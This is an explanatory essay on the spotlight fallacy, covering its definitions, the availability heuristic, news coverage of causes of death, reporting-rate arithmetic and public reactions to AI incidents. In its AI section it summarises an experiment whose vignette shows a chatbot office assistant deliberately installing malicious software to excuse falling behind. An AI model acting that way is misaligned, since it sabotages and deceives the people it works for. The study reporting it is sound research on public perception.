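# The spotlight fallacy: treating headline cases as the whole class

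## What the spotlight fallacy is and why it is tempting

The spotlight fallacy is the error of treating cases that get attention in the news or on social media as representative of the whole class of people, events or systems they belong to. It is an informal fallacy, an argument whose premises, even when true, give its conclusion too little support. People commit it when reasoning about crime, foreign countries and political movements, and more recently about artificial intelligence, where embarrassing failures and impressive demonstrations both make news.

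Michael LaBossiere, a philosopher at Florida A&M University, has written the fullest account of it. LaBossiere (2002), in *A Fallacy Recognition Handbook*, describes a person who "uncritically assumes that all members or cases of a certain class or type" resemble the ones that the media cover most. He sets the argument out in two lines, roughly as follows:

1. Xs with quality Q get a great deal of media coverage.
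2. Therefore, all Xs have quality Q.

LaBossiere gives the example of a mass murderer from Old Town, Maine. However much coverage the man got, it would not justify concluding that everyone else in Old Town is a mass murderer. The premise can be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. He finds it somewhat odd that people reason this way, because the media mostly cover people and events that are out of the ordinary.

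### How the definition changed

LaBossiere wrote Fallacy Tutorial Pro 3.0, a tutorial for Macintosh computers copyrighted 1995, and allowed the Nizkor Project, a website that answers Holocaust denial, to republish the text online as *Fallacies* (1995). Spotlight is the fortieth of the 42 fallacies in the Nizkor index. The handbook followed in 2002, with a revision in March 2004. In *110 Fallacies*, LaBossiere (2023) rewrote the entry at much greater length and defined the fallacy more loosely.

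The conclusion is now that "all or most" Xs have the quality, and he softened the examples to match. In the handbook, the bad conclusion about Old Town is that everyone there is a mass murderer. In the later book, it is that the town has a significant population of mass murderers. The handbook also has people who saw coverage of abortion doctors being shot and came to believe that all opponents of abortion would gun down a doctor. In the later book, they believe this about many activists.

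Bo Bennett leaves the quantity out altogether. In Logically Fallacious' *Spotlight Fallacy*, an entry in his online catalogue, the error is to assume that media coverage of a class is "representative of the class or category in whole". His version of the argument runs from the premise that the media keep describing X as Y to the conclusion that X can be described as Y. (He makes an exception for complete and unbiased coverage of a small class.)

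The looser wordings fit real arguments better, because hardly anyone defends "all". One harmless resident of Old Town refutes it, and a speaker who has said "all" will usually retreat to "most of them" or "a lot of them" without giving up anything that mattered to him. Fears and policies rest on these weaker claims. A definition that required "all" would therefore leave out nearly everyone who makes the mistake, even though heavy coverage is no better a guide to most members of a class than to all of them.

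A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, as LaBossiere points out about hasty generalization. Perhaps most Xs do have quality Q. Identifying a spotlight fallacy shows only that the coverage gives no good reason to think so.

### Two inferences under one name

The examples in the catalogues mix two steps. In one, people infer what a class is like from what its publicised members are like. In a dialogue that LaBossiere has kept since the handbook, Bill tells Jane that she cannot be a feminist, because the feminists he spent the summer watching on talk shows seemed bitter, whereas she talks about equal rights and making her own way. Jane answers that there are many types of feminism besides those that get media attention. Bill's argument is one of the few that needs "all", because if only most feminists were like the ones on television, Jane could easily be one of the others.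 In another dialogue, Joe treats the city of New York as if it were the whole state. He refuses to visit New York because the news shows him nothing but concrete and pollution, and Sam replies that much of the state is farmland and forest.

The other step is to infer how often something happens from how much coverage it gets. Bennett's first example in Logically Fallacious is the argument that America must be a very dangerous place because we constantly hear about street crime. He objects that the media do not report all the non-crimes. LaBossiere now gives this step its own form: X receives extensive coverage, so X is likely to occur. To show the error, he imagines a person who wins two major lotteries, is struck by lightning and is bitten by a shark, all on one day. The story would be widely covered, but no one would conclude from it that such days are common.

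Correcting the two errors takes different facts. Bill needs to meet a fair selection of feminists. Someone worried about street crime needs a count of crimes and a denominator, meaning the total number of cases, publicised or not, from which that count comes. Repetition matters only for the worry about crime, because a hundred broadcasts of one theft are evidence of only one theft. In a dialogue that LaBossiere added in 2023, Melinda has seen months of posts about shoplifting and concludes that it must be a real problem, while her friend Jackie has noticed that the posts mostly showed the same few videos.

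Some arguments take both steps at once, going directly from the volume of stories to a claim about most of a class. In LaBossiere's dialogue about children and the internet, Ann admits that she has no idea how many online predators there are, but reasons that with so much coverage, most people online must be dangerous.

Either way, the arguer ends with a frequency claim, a claim about how often something happens or what share of a class has some feature. A well-documented publicised case does support an existence claim, that the thing can happen or has happened at least once. Bennett's second example shows the difference. A man who had trouble walking prays to a recently dead Pope and then walks normally, the news reports it, and a viewer decides that miracles are all around us. Even if the man did recover, the viewer has learned nothing about how often prayer is followed by recovery, because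 working that out requires counting the failures too, and nobody broadcasts the people who prayed and then died.

LaBossiere also warns against overcorrecting, which he calls a Reverse Spotlight: deciding that something must be rare because the media cover it so much. His example is someone who distrusts the press on guns and so assumes that school shootings are less likely than they are. The amount of coverage alone doesn't show whether something is common or rare.

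### Neighbouring fallacies

Several better-known errors overlap with this one, and LaBossiere thinks that many spotlight arguments commit three of them together.

Hasty generalization means drawing a conclusion from too small a sample. In the handbook's example, an English student sees two albino squirrels on his second day in Ohio and writes home that American squirrels are white. Biased sample, which LaBossiere also calls biased generalization, means drawing a conclusion from a sample selected in a way that favours some members over others. Misleading vividness means letting a few dramatic events outweigh good statistics. Anecdotal evidence means using a story instead of a sample, whether the story comes from a brother-in-law or a newspaper.

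The spotlight fallacy is most closely related to the biased sample fallacy, which LaBossiere illustrates with a truckload of small metal and plastic balls. A man draws his sample with a magnet and concludes that the truck holds mostly metal. News selection works like the magnet. Each kind of case has its own reporting rate, the chance that a case of that kind is publicised, and the rate is far higher for a murder than for a quiet evening. Collecting more examples, the usual cure for hasty generalization, therefore doesn't correct the spotlight fallacy when the new examples also come from the news, because they are selected in the same way.

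Fallacy Files' *The Anecdotal Fallacy* classes the anecdotal fallacy as a kind of biased sample. It adds that a set of anecdotes from the news is especially unlikely to be representative, since "journalists tend to write about unusually extreme events".

The "spotlight effect" in psychology is unrelated. It is the tendency of people to believe that others notice them more than others really do.

### The availability heuristic

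People readily fall for the spotlight fallacy, and LaBossiere attributes this partly to the availability heuristic. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who coined the term, wrote in *Availability* that a person uses the heuristic when he judges how common or likely something is from "the ease with which instances or associations could be brought to mind". He can do this without recalling any instances, as long as he has a sense of how easy it would be to recall them.

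This is often a sensible way to judge frequency, because common things are generally easier to remember than rare ones. It becomes unreliable when something other than frequency makes a thing easy to recall. One of their ten studies showed that fame can have this effect.

Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names, read at a rate of one every two seconds. Two lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. The famous names included Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and the less famous ones included William Fulbright and Lana Turner. Some listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. On average they recalled about 12 of the famous people but only about 8 of the others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women. Eighty of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

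A difference of one name in 39 is too small to notice by ear, so about half the group should have been right by guessing. But publicity the names had received outside the experiment determined most people's answers. The experiment is close to a small-scale example of the spotlight fallacy, but it shows an error of counting, since nobody in it made an argument.

More generally, the heuristic is a mental shortcut that ends in an impression, while the fallacy is a faulty argument with coverage as its premise. Either can occur without the other. In another of the 1973 studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. A majority, 105, chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in the third. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third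 place, so the heuristic misled people without any media coverage. An analyst who counts articles in a database and reports the total as a crime trend commits the fallacy without relying on memory. So does the propagandist in LaBossiere's account, who plants a story in the media and then cites the coverage as proof of it, and who may not believe his own conclusion.

Still, the two usually occur together. News coverage makes a kind of event easy to recall, which makes it feel common. An argument based on that coverage then seems to confirm what people already felt.

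### Causes of death, in the news and in people's heads

Causes of death are a good test of this because governments count deaths and newspaper coverage can be measured. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon which of two causes kills more Americans, using 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes. Both groups were mostly right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they were often wrong when the numbers were closer. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidental death was 25 times as frequent as death from stroke. Suicide was more common than homicide, but fewer than a third of either group said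 so.

In another experiment, the researchers told students the true yearly death toll from one cause, either 50,000 from road accidents or 1,000 from electrocution, and asked them to estimate the tolls from the other 40 causes. The students estimated that accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed 15 times as many.

Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguished two patterns in these errors. People overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones, a shift towards the middle that can occur without media influence. People also overestimated some causes (accidents, tornadoes, floods, cancer) and underestimated others (diabetes, asthma, tuberculosis) relative to causes of similar frequency.

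To see whether news coverage could explain the second pattern, the researchers checked the local daily, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, for every day of alternate months in 1975. They counted the deaths it reported and measured the column space each cause received. Homicide took up 5,043 square inches and all diseases together took up 727, although disease killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did. The paper reported 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes.

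After the researchers adjusted for how common each cause of death really was, the number of deaths the newspaper reported from it correlated with the students' remaining errors at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). How often people had lost someone they knew to that cause correlated with the same errors at only 0.19. These results cover one newspaper in one town, and a correlation is not enough to establish that reading it caused the errors. Editors and readers may both be drawn to the same dramatic deaths.

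The skew in coverage has persisted as local daily newspapers have declined. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie and two colleagues, looks at 15 causes that accounted for 76 percent of American deaths in 2023. It compares each cause's share of the deaths with its share of mentions in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the multiple was over 18,000. The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, so reading both a left-leaning and a right-leaning source does little to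 correct the skew.

Our World in Data offers a mundane explanation for why news coverage of deaths doesn't match what people die of. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same every day. A murder story is about a particular person, and readers click on it. Our World in Data asks readers to keep the mismatch in mind, but doesn't ask newspapers to match their coverage to the mortality tables.

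Terrorism is the extreme case over longer periods too. From 1975 to 2025 it killed 3,577 people in the United States, most of them on 11 September 2001. That is about 70 deaths a year and 0.35 percent of all murders, and a resident's yearly risk was about 1 in 4 million. A person who knows these figures and still fears an attack has not necessarily reasoned badly. LaBossiere gives the example of someone who knows that skydiving accidents are rare but refuses to jump because an accident would be so bad. This person would be making an error if he thought an accident was likely.

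Does coverage really shape what people believe about such risks? Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, complained that researchers had mostly used the availability heuristic to explain errors they had already found. They turned four rival accounts of how people judge risks into numerical predictions and asked 45 students in Berlin to judge the 106 pairs from 1978.

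Two of the accounts were versions of availability. In one, people think of deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances. If a group can recall 30 such deaths from one cause and 10 from another, about three quarters of people should pick the first as the more common. In the other, people go by how familiar a cause sounds, which the researchers estimated by counting phrases such as "died from breast cancer" in a large archive of German newspapers. In the third account, people keep a roughly accurate tally of real frequencies, but their estimates are squeezed towards the average. In the fourth, they judge each risk by its general category, such as disease or natural hazard.

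Cases among acquaintances and the rough running tally predicted the students' choices about equally well, and both did clearly better than newspaper mentions. Newspaper mentions predicted best only in a separate test with pairs of cancers.

This counts against the view that people simply absorb their picture of the world from the news. The students were right 71 percent of the time, and the deaths they were likely to know of at first hand explained their answers better than press coverage did. But the press measure was crude, because it counted phrases rather than stories about particular deaths. It also matched the real ranking of the causes fairly closely (a correlation of 0.74), so it may have missed much of the skew that a count of reported deaths shows.

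The 1978 figures also suggest that both findings can be true. There, too, the students' overall estimates correlated far more strongly with deaths among people they knew (about 0.9) than with newspaper reports (about 0.55). Newspaper reports correlated more strongly only with the errors in those estimates. On this reading, personal experience gives people a serviceable ranking of common dangers, and news coverage distorts it for particular ones. The spotlight fallacy would then be most likely with classes that most people encounter only in the news.

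Knowing about the bias seems to offer little protection. In their last experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues explained these errors and asked their subjects to avoid them, but the subjects could not.

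## How to test a conclusion drawn from publicised cases

In early 2025 a run of aviation accidents made the news in the United States, among them a mid-air collision over the Potomac River. On 17 February someone on the social network Threads wrote of "a 400% increase in plane crashes" and blamed mass firings by the government. PolitiFact found such claims misleading. Anyone can test a conclusion of this sort in five steps:

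1. State the conclusion, and decide whether it is an existence claim, a frequency claim, a claim about most or all members of a class, or a claim about a trend.
2. Name the class exactly.
3. Ask how the cases became public, and how likely other cases were to stay unknown.
4. Find the denominator, or else a sample that nobody chose for its news value.
5. Weigh how bad the thing is separately from how often it happens.

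### The conclusion and the class

A frequency claim needs a count and a denominator, and a trend claim needs counts from at least two periods, made in the same way. People often switch from one kind of claim to another without noticing. Someone starts with "planes do crash", which is true, and ends with "flying isn't safe any more", and the same footage seems to support both. It helps to write the conclusion as a single sentence that states the quantity.

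The class also needs a precise definition. "Plane crashes" could mean only airliner crashes that kill passengers, or every accident to any civil aircraft, including single-engine private planes, which have a much worse safety record. Another Threads post from the same days listed events between 29 January and 15 February, and PolitiFact noted that not all of them were fatal or involved passenger flights. Someone who counts every minor accident this winter but remembers only last winter's disasters will find an increase even if there wasn't one.

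### How the cases became public

Suppose that a share p of a class has some feature. A case with the feature has a reporting rate of a, and a case without it has a reporting rate of b. Out of N cases, Npa have the feature and become public, while N(1 − p)b lack it and become public. N cancels out, so the share of publicised cases that have the feature is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In an invented class of 100 million people, 1 in 10,000 has committed a certain crime. The news covers 1 in 100 of the offenders and 1 in 10 million of everyone else, or 100 offenders and about 10 other people. Even if every story is accurate, someone who knows the class only from the news hears about roughly 110 of its members, and about 91 percent of those are offenders, compared with 0.01 percent of the whole class.

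The formula also runs backwards. If s is the share among publicised cases, then

p = sb / (sb + (1 − s)a)

This is easier with odds. The odds that a member of the class who is in the news is an offender are 10 to 1, and offenders are 100,000 times as likely as other members to be in the news. Dividing 10 by 100,000 gives odds of 1 to 10,000 in the class as a whole.

Only the ratio of a to b matters here, but people seldom know it accurately. If the estimates of a and b could each be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the ratio could be anything from 1,000 to 10 million, and the true share anything from about 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

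| Ratio of reporting rates (a/b) | True share, if 91% of publicised cases have the feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | about 1 in a million |

So the figure of 91 percent, taken alone, is compatible with almost any true share.

A ratio of 100,000 may look contrived, but real ones can be as large. In the comparison of deaths and news coverage by Our World in Data, heart disease caused 29 percent of the deaths and got 2.8 percent of the mentions in the *New York Times*. Combined with the paper's figures for violent deaths, this works out at roughly 450 times as many mentions per death for homicide as for heart disease, and about 190,000 times as many for terrorism. (One attack can produce hundreds of articles, so mentions per death are only a rough guide to reporting rates.)

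López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested whether 186 students in Valencia would make this correction by themselves. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one, but each blue one with only a 10 percent chance. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held, for a possible prize of ten euros. In the formula, a is 1 and b is 0.1, so if the urn held 40 red balls, about 87 percent of the balls shown would be red.

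Students who knew this rule guessed 60 red balls 31 percent of the time, close to the correct rate of one third. A second group, who knew only that some draws stayed hidden, guessed 60 in 53 percent of rounds, and a third group, who didn't know even that, did so in 57 percent. Both groups grew more confident over the rounds and were about as confident as the students who knew the rule, even though many of them saw samples much redder than any of the possible urns. Having studied statistics made no difference. Enke, in *What You See Is All There Is*, likewise found that many participants took the average of what they could see as the average of the whole population.

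A reader who knows only that "the news is selective" is like the second group in the Valencia experiment, who were warned but did no better for it. Being given the ratio did help. Real readers can only guess at that ratio, and the experiment didn't test guesses, so it is unclear how much a rough figure would help. But writing one down at least makes the reader consider how wrong it could be.

### Why more examples do not help

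Collecting more examples doesn't show whether a problem is more common in one group than in others, as Scott Alexander explained in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He took the title from Alyssa Vance's term "Chinese robber fallacy", which means attacking a group over a problem that other groups have just as much. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, an accuser has a million true examples. Listeners could hear all of them and still not know whether Chinese people rob more than anyone else. To find out, they would need to compare the rate in China with the rate elsewhere.

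Alexander's post opens with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, harassed colleagues or hired a killer. He then admits that he picked the profession more or less at random, because a cardiologist had yelled at him. As far as he knows, cardiologists are as ethical as people in any other profession.

Alexander also asks what people can conclude from the stories of police brutality they have heard. Someone who thinks the United States has 100,000 police officers, and then learns that it has ten million, should cut his estimate of the rate of brutality to a hundredth of what it was. He declines to say how many officers there are and tells readers to look it up. People who do not know the number should not declare brutality rare either.

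Gwern's essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* applies this reasoning to the news as a whole. Littlewood's law holds that an ordinary person experiences a "miracle", an event with odds of about one in a million, roughly once a month because so many things happen to them. Something that happens to one person in a billion each month will happen eight times a month in a world of 8 billion people. Journalists could therefore fill the news entirely with extreme flukes and report each one accurately. Ten stories about bad behaviour can reveal a good deal about the people in a village of 100, but Gwern thinks they teach "nothing, really" about a "global village" of 10 billion. The reported cases also become more extreme as the population and the media grow.

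Publicised cases are poor evidence of how often something happens, but a single case can show that it is possible. One of Gwern's examples is the Germanwings crash, in which a pilot used security measures meant to stop hijackers to crash an airliner deliberately. The crash is almost no evidence of how often pilots do this, but it was enough to prove to airlines that a locked cockpit door can keep out the wrong person.

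Often no one has counted the whole class, but a small sample can still be useful if news value played no part in choosing it. Gwern suggests reading ten random stories instead of the ten that are trending, or asking ten followers a question instead of relying on the ten comments that happened to appear. These samples are also biased, though usually less so. If 30 randomly chosen members of a class all lack a feature, the feature's true share is probably below 10 percent, since a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size. A sample of 30 can therefore refute the claim that most members have the feature, but distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes thousands of cases.

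### Trends

If each failure counts once, however many outlets cover it, the number of stories about something going wrong is a product of three numbers:

stories = uses × failure rate × reporting rate

Suppose people use a machine a million times in one year. It fails once in 1,000 uses, and 1 percent of the failures make the news, which gives 1,000 failures and 10 stories. The next year people use it three million times, it fails once in 2,000 uses, and 2 percent of the failures make the news, which gives 1,500 failures and 30 stories. The number of stories has tripled, although each use is half as likely to end in failure. The number of failures has still risen by half, which matters to a hospital treating the injured but not to someone deciding whether to use the machine.

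The same test applies to the aviation scare of 2025. Axios' *Is it safe to fly?* (2025) counted 13 fatal accidents in American civil aviation by 21 February. January and February of 2024 had 31, and the same months of the three years before that had between 28 and 39. The 2025 count was about a week short, but matching 2024 would have taken 18 more fatal accidents in that week. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports that commercial airlines worldwide made 38 million flights in 2025, more than in 2024, but had 85 accidents, down from 95.

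The reporting rate may well have gone up. Good Morning America (2025) gave this as one reason accidents seemed more frequent, since nearly everyone now carries a good camera and a dramatic video can go viral in seconds. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure any change in the reporting rate.

A reporting rate can also rise because someone is dealing with the problem. López-Pérez and his co-authors give the example of an anti-corruption agency that gets better at its job, so more scandals reach the newspapers and the public concludes that corruption is getting worse. Americans have also long misjudged the trend in crime. According to Our World in Data, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, although crime rates fell a lot over that period.

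### Severity

There were 623 American aviation accidents from January to July 2025, down from 729 in the same months of 2024. Airport Technology (2025) reported that deaths still rose because a few of the crashes killed many people. The rise in deaths therefore did not mean that planes were crashing more often.

Deciding what to do about a risk depends on how severe the harm would be as well as how often it happens. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 costs ten cents on average. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million costs ten dollars on average, so the rarer loss justifies a hundred times as much spending on prevention. LaBossiere's reluctant skydiver can be reasonable for the same reason.

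### When publicised cases are good evidence

One verified case proves that something can happen, however unusual the case is. It has to be verified because a vivid story can be false. Gwern describes a clip from a scripted Netflix series, in which pupils fall ill in a school cafeteria after a prank with laxatives, that probably convinced hundreds of thousands of people it was real. Verified cases also set a minimum for the total. If reporters have confirmed 40 deaths from a faulty heater, at least 40 people have died, however many people used the heater.

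Publicised cases can also support a claim about a whole class if the reporting rates are equal. When a equals b, the formula reduces to p, so the share in the news is the true share. This is why the exception Logically Fallacious makes for small classes works. The press covered every crewed Moon landing, successful or not, so someone who knew them only from the news would have a fair picture of how they went.

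For some events the reporting rate is close to 1. The crash of a large airliner almost always makes the news, so the number of separate crashes reported in a year is close to the true number, and if none were reported, very probably none happened. Working out the crash rate then requires only the number of flights.

Coverage is some evidence for a claim when the coverage would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that burglary in his town has risen, and then reads a burst of reports about separate burglaries. If such a burst is three times as likely when burglary has risen as when it hasn't, he should raise his estimate to about 43 percent. If the police began posting every burglary online that month, he should expect the burst either way and stay at 20 percent.

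### The objection to fallacy labels

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people should give up fallacy labels altogether. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, he recalls sending his students to look for fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere, and labelled arguments instead of engaging with them. On closer inspection, most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies. When Boudry tried the exercise himself, he found almost no fallacies.

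Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, put the objection as a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition covers only arguments that claim to prove their conclusion, or at least to support it very strongly. Such arguments are plainly bad, but hardly anyone makes them. A looser definition covers plenty of real arguments, but many of those are reasonable. For example, someone eats wild mushrooms, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushrooms. This is sensible, since some mushrooms are poisonous and the person isn't usually sick, but by the textbook it is the post hoc fallacy, the error of inferring a cause from mere sequence.

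The spotlight fallacy fits this dilemma well. Its definitions have loosened from "all" to "most" or to no quantity at all, much as we would expect from the Fork. The looser argument, that something so often in the news is probably common, is sometimes reasonable, as it was with the burglaries.

Steven Novella, a sceptic and blogger, replied in The NESS's *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017) that real bad arguments mostly lie between the two extremes, and that people qualify them just enough to make them sound reasonable. Boudry (2018), in *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”*, complained that readers who insisted fallacies were everywhere hadn't sent him examples.

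For this fallacy there are examples. The claim of a 400 percent rise in plane crashes was not a cautious one. The Valencia students, with money at stake, treated a heavily selected sample as if it were a fair one. Boudry believes that most people intuitively grasp the basic rules of probability, and the students who knew the selection rule bear him out. The other two groups do not, and people who follow the news are much more like them. (An urn is still a good deal simpler than a newspaper.)

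Naming a fallacy does not settle whether an argument is bad. *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) separates two tasks that critics tend to combine. The critic first describes the type of argument without judging it, and only then assesses it by stated criteria. Here the type is "an argument from publicised cases to a class", which may be good or bad. If the conclusion is about the share of a class with some feature, the main criterion is whether cases with and without the feature are reported at similar enough rates to support it. The strength of the inference depends largely on the ratio of those rates, a to b. A formula can therefore capture much of the gradient between strong and weak arguments of this kind, although Boudry says that no rigid formal scheme can do so for arguments in general.

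Boudry and his co-authors could accept all this and still call the label superfluous, since the formula can test the conclusion without it. They suggest responding to a suspected fallacy by asking the arguer for the missing premises, and they think, mostly rightly, that the word "fallacy" gets in the way. "Spotlight fallacy" is a useful reminder to ask about reporting rates, but a poor basis for rejecting an argument. Downes agrees with much of Boudry's complaint but kept teaching fallacies. He taught students that spotting the signs of one is only the first of three steps, and that the signs often mislead.

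People can also use the label to dismiss true reports. Suppose a newspaper documents that a hospital gave three patients the wrong drug, and a spokesman answers that this is the spotlight fallacy because the hospital treats thousands of people a year. Thousands of correct prescriptions don't refute the report that three patients got the wrong drug. His objection would be valid if the newspaper had said that the hospital usually gets prescriptions wrong. If he believes such errors are rare, he can publish the error rate, since the hospital has the total needed to calculate it.

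## Judging AI failures and incidents in the news

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, used to get 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 an algorithm used by the state cut her allowance to 32 hours without explanation. Someone who reads about her may well expect algorithms in other states to make similar mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants, whether people would generalise as much if a human official had made the cut.

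In one study, 205 people read a news article about Dobbs. Some read an altered version in which a person made the decision instead of an algorithm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or, for the altered version, a person) working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but gaps of similar size appeared in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in technology. People generalised one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than one person's failure to other people, which the researchers call algorithmic transference.

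People may generalise more from an algorithm's error than from a person's because they think algorithms are all much alike. In a second study, 502 people learned that 35 to 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, which gave everyone the same starting error rate. They rated the algorithms that do this work as more similar to one another than the people who do it (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. Those who did well on a quiz about AI generalised just as much as those who did badly.

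A third study tested the explanation. Some participants read a note explaining that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. Without the note, the expected error ratings were 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a gap that could be due to chance. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the original gap, it should have persisted despite the note, so the result supports the similarity account. However, the note nearly gave participants the conclusion, and news stories seldom include one like it.

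These experiments show that people treat algorithms and officials differently, but we can't tell which they judge more accurately because nobody measured Kentucky's real error rate. The inference can still harm the people who make it. In a later study, people who had read about an algorithm's errors were less inclined to apply for disability benefits they needed than people who had read about a person's errors.

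*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports a less consistent result for wrongdoing. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that did its work normally or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The bad behaviour raised people's ratings of how immorally chatbot assistants in general would act, from 2.74 to 3.93 on a 7-point scale. For human assistants, the ratings rose from 2.67 to 3.49, which was not a significantly smaller increase.

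In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated how prone AIs and humans in general were to immorality. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but the rating for humans hardly moved (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and her co-authors tentatively suggest that people see humanity as too varied to judge by one member. Participants had also known humans all their lives, so one more example may have added little. Even after reading about a bad AI, they rated AIs as less prone to immorality than humans, so the double standard was in how much a single case changed their opinion.

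### When one AI is evidence about another

People are partly right to generalise more from an algorithm than from a person. Unlike two benefits officers, two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output, so a fault in one is almost certainly in the other. Models from different companies have less in common, although they may have learned from much of the same text. It is therefore safer to generalise from one copy of a model to another than from one model to a different one, and a worried Kentucky resident should first find out whether their state bought the same software as Arkansas.

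On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and in November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software. The crash was a good reason to change every Cruise car, because they all ran the same software. It was much weaker evidence about cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which had different software and sensors.

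The crash also couldn't show how often driverless cars hurt people compared with human drivers, which requires crash rates per mile for both. Waymo's own researchers published such a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January of that year. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers on comparable roads, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

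Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. The human crash rate is also partly an estimate, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas driverless-car companies must report theirs to the federal government. And the cars drove in only a few, mostly warm cities. The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would be expected to have less than one in 56.7 million miles. But the figures are far better evidence about injuries on those roads than the Cruise video is, though they don't show how safe another company's cars are.

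### What incident counts measure

Most uses of AI have no equivalent to a count of miles, so people turn to catalogues of incidents. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends on the press even more directly, because its software scans news from around the world and sorts the articles. Longoni and her co-authors wrote that the press had reported over 370 incidents in three years, 140 of them in government, a figure they took from a third catalogue, AIAAIC.

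Totals like these are minimums, because they rarely include incidents that no journalist hears about. They can still show what kinds of failure have happened, which is useful to someone about to deploy a similar system.

Stanford University's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users to about 300 million. If overall AI use also tripled and the reporting rate stayed the same, incidents per use fell by almost half. Both assumptions are doubtful, because weekly users of one chatbot are a poor measure of all AI use and journalists were paying more attention to AI by 2024. Many of the incidents were also deepfakes that people made on purpose. The count could therefore have risen whether AI became more reliable or less.

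### A viral mistake and a planned test

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, included advice to put glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. A screenshot of the answer spread worldwide. Google replied that such examples mostly came from uncommon queries. The screenshot was real and the reply may have been true, but users couldn't work out an error rate from either. Estimating one requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers.

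Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on common questions about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which listed registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

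Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were mistaken or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. Someone who saw Claude make a mistake and concluded that "AI" gets a third of voting questions wrong would greatly overestimate the error rate of most of the services tested.

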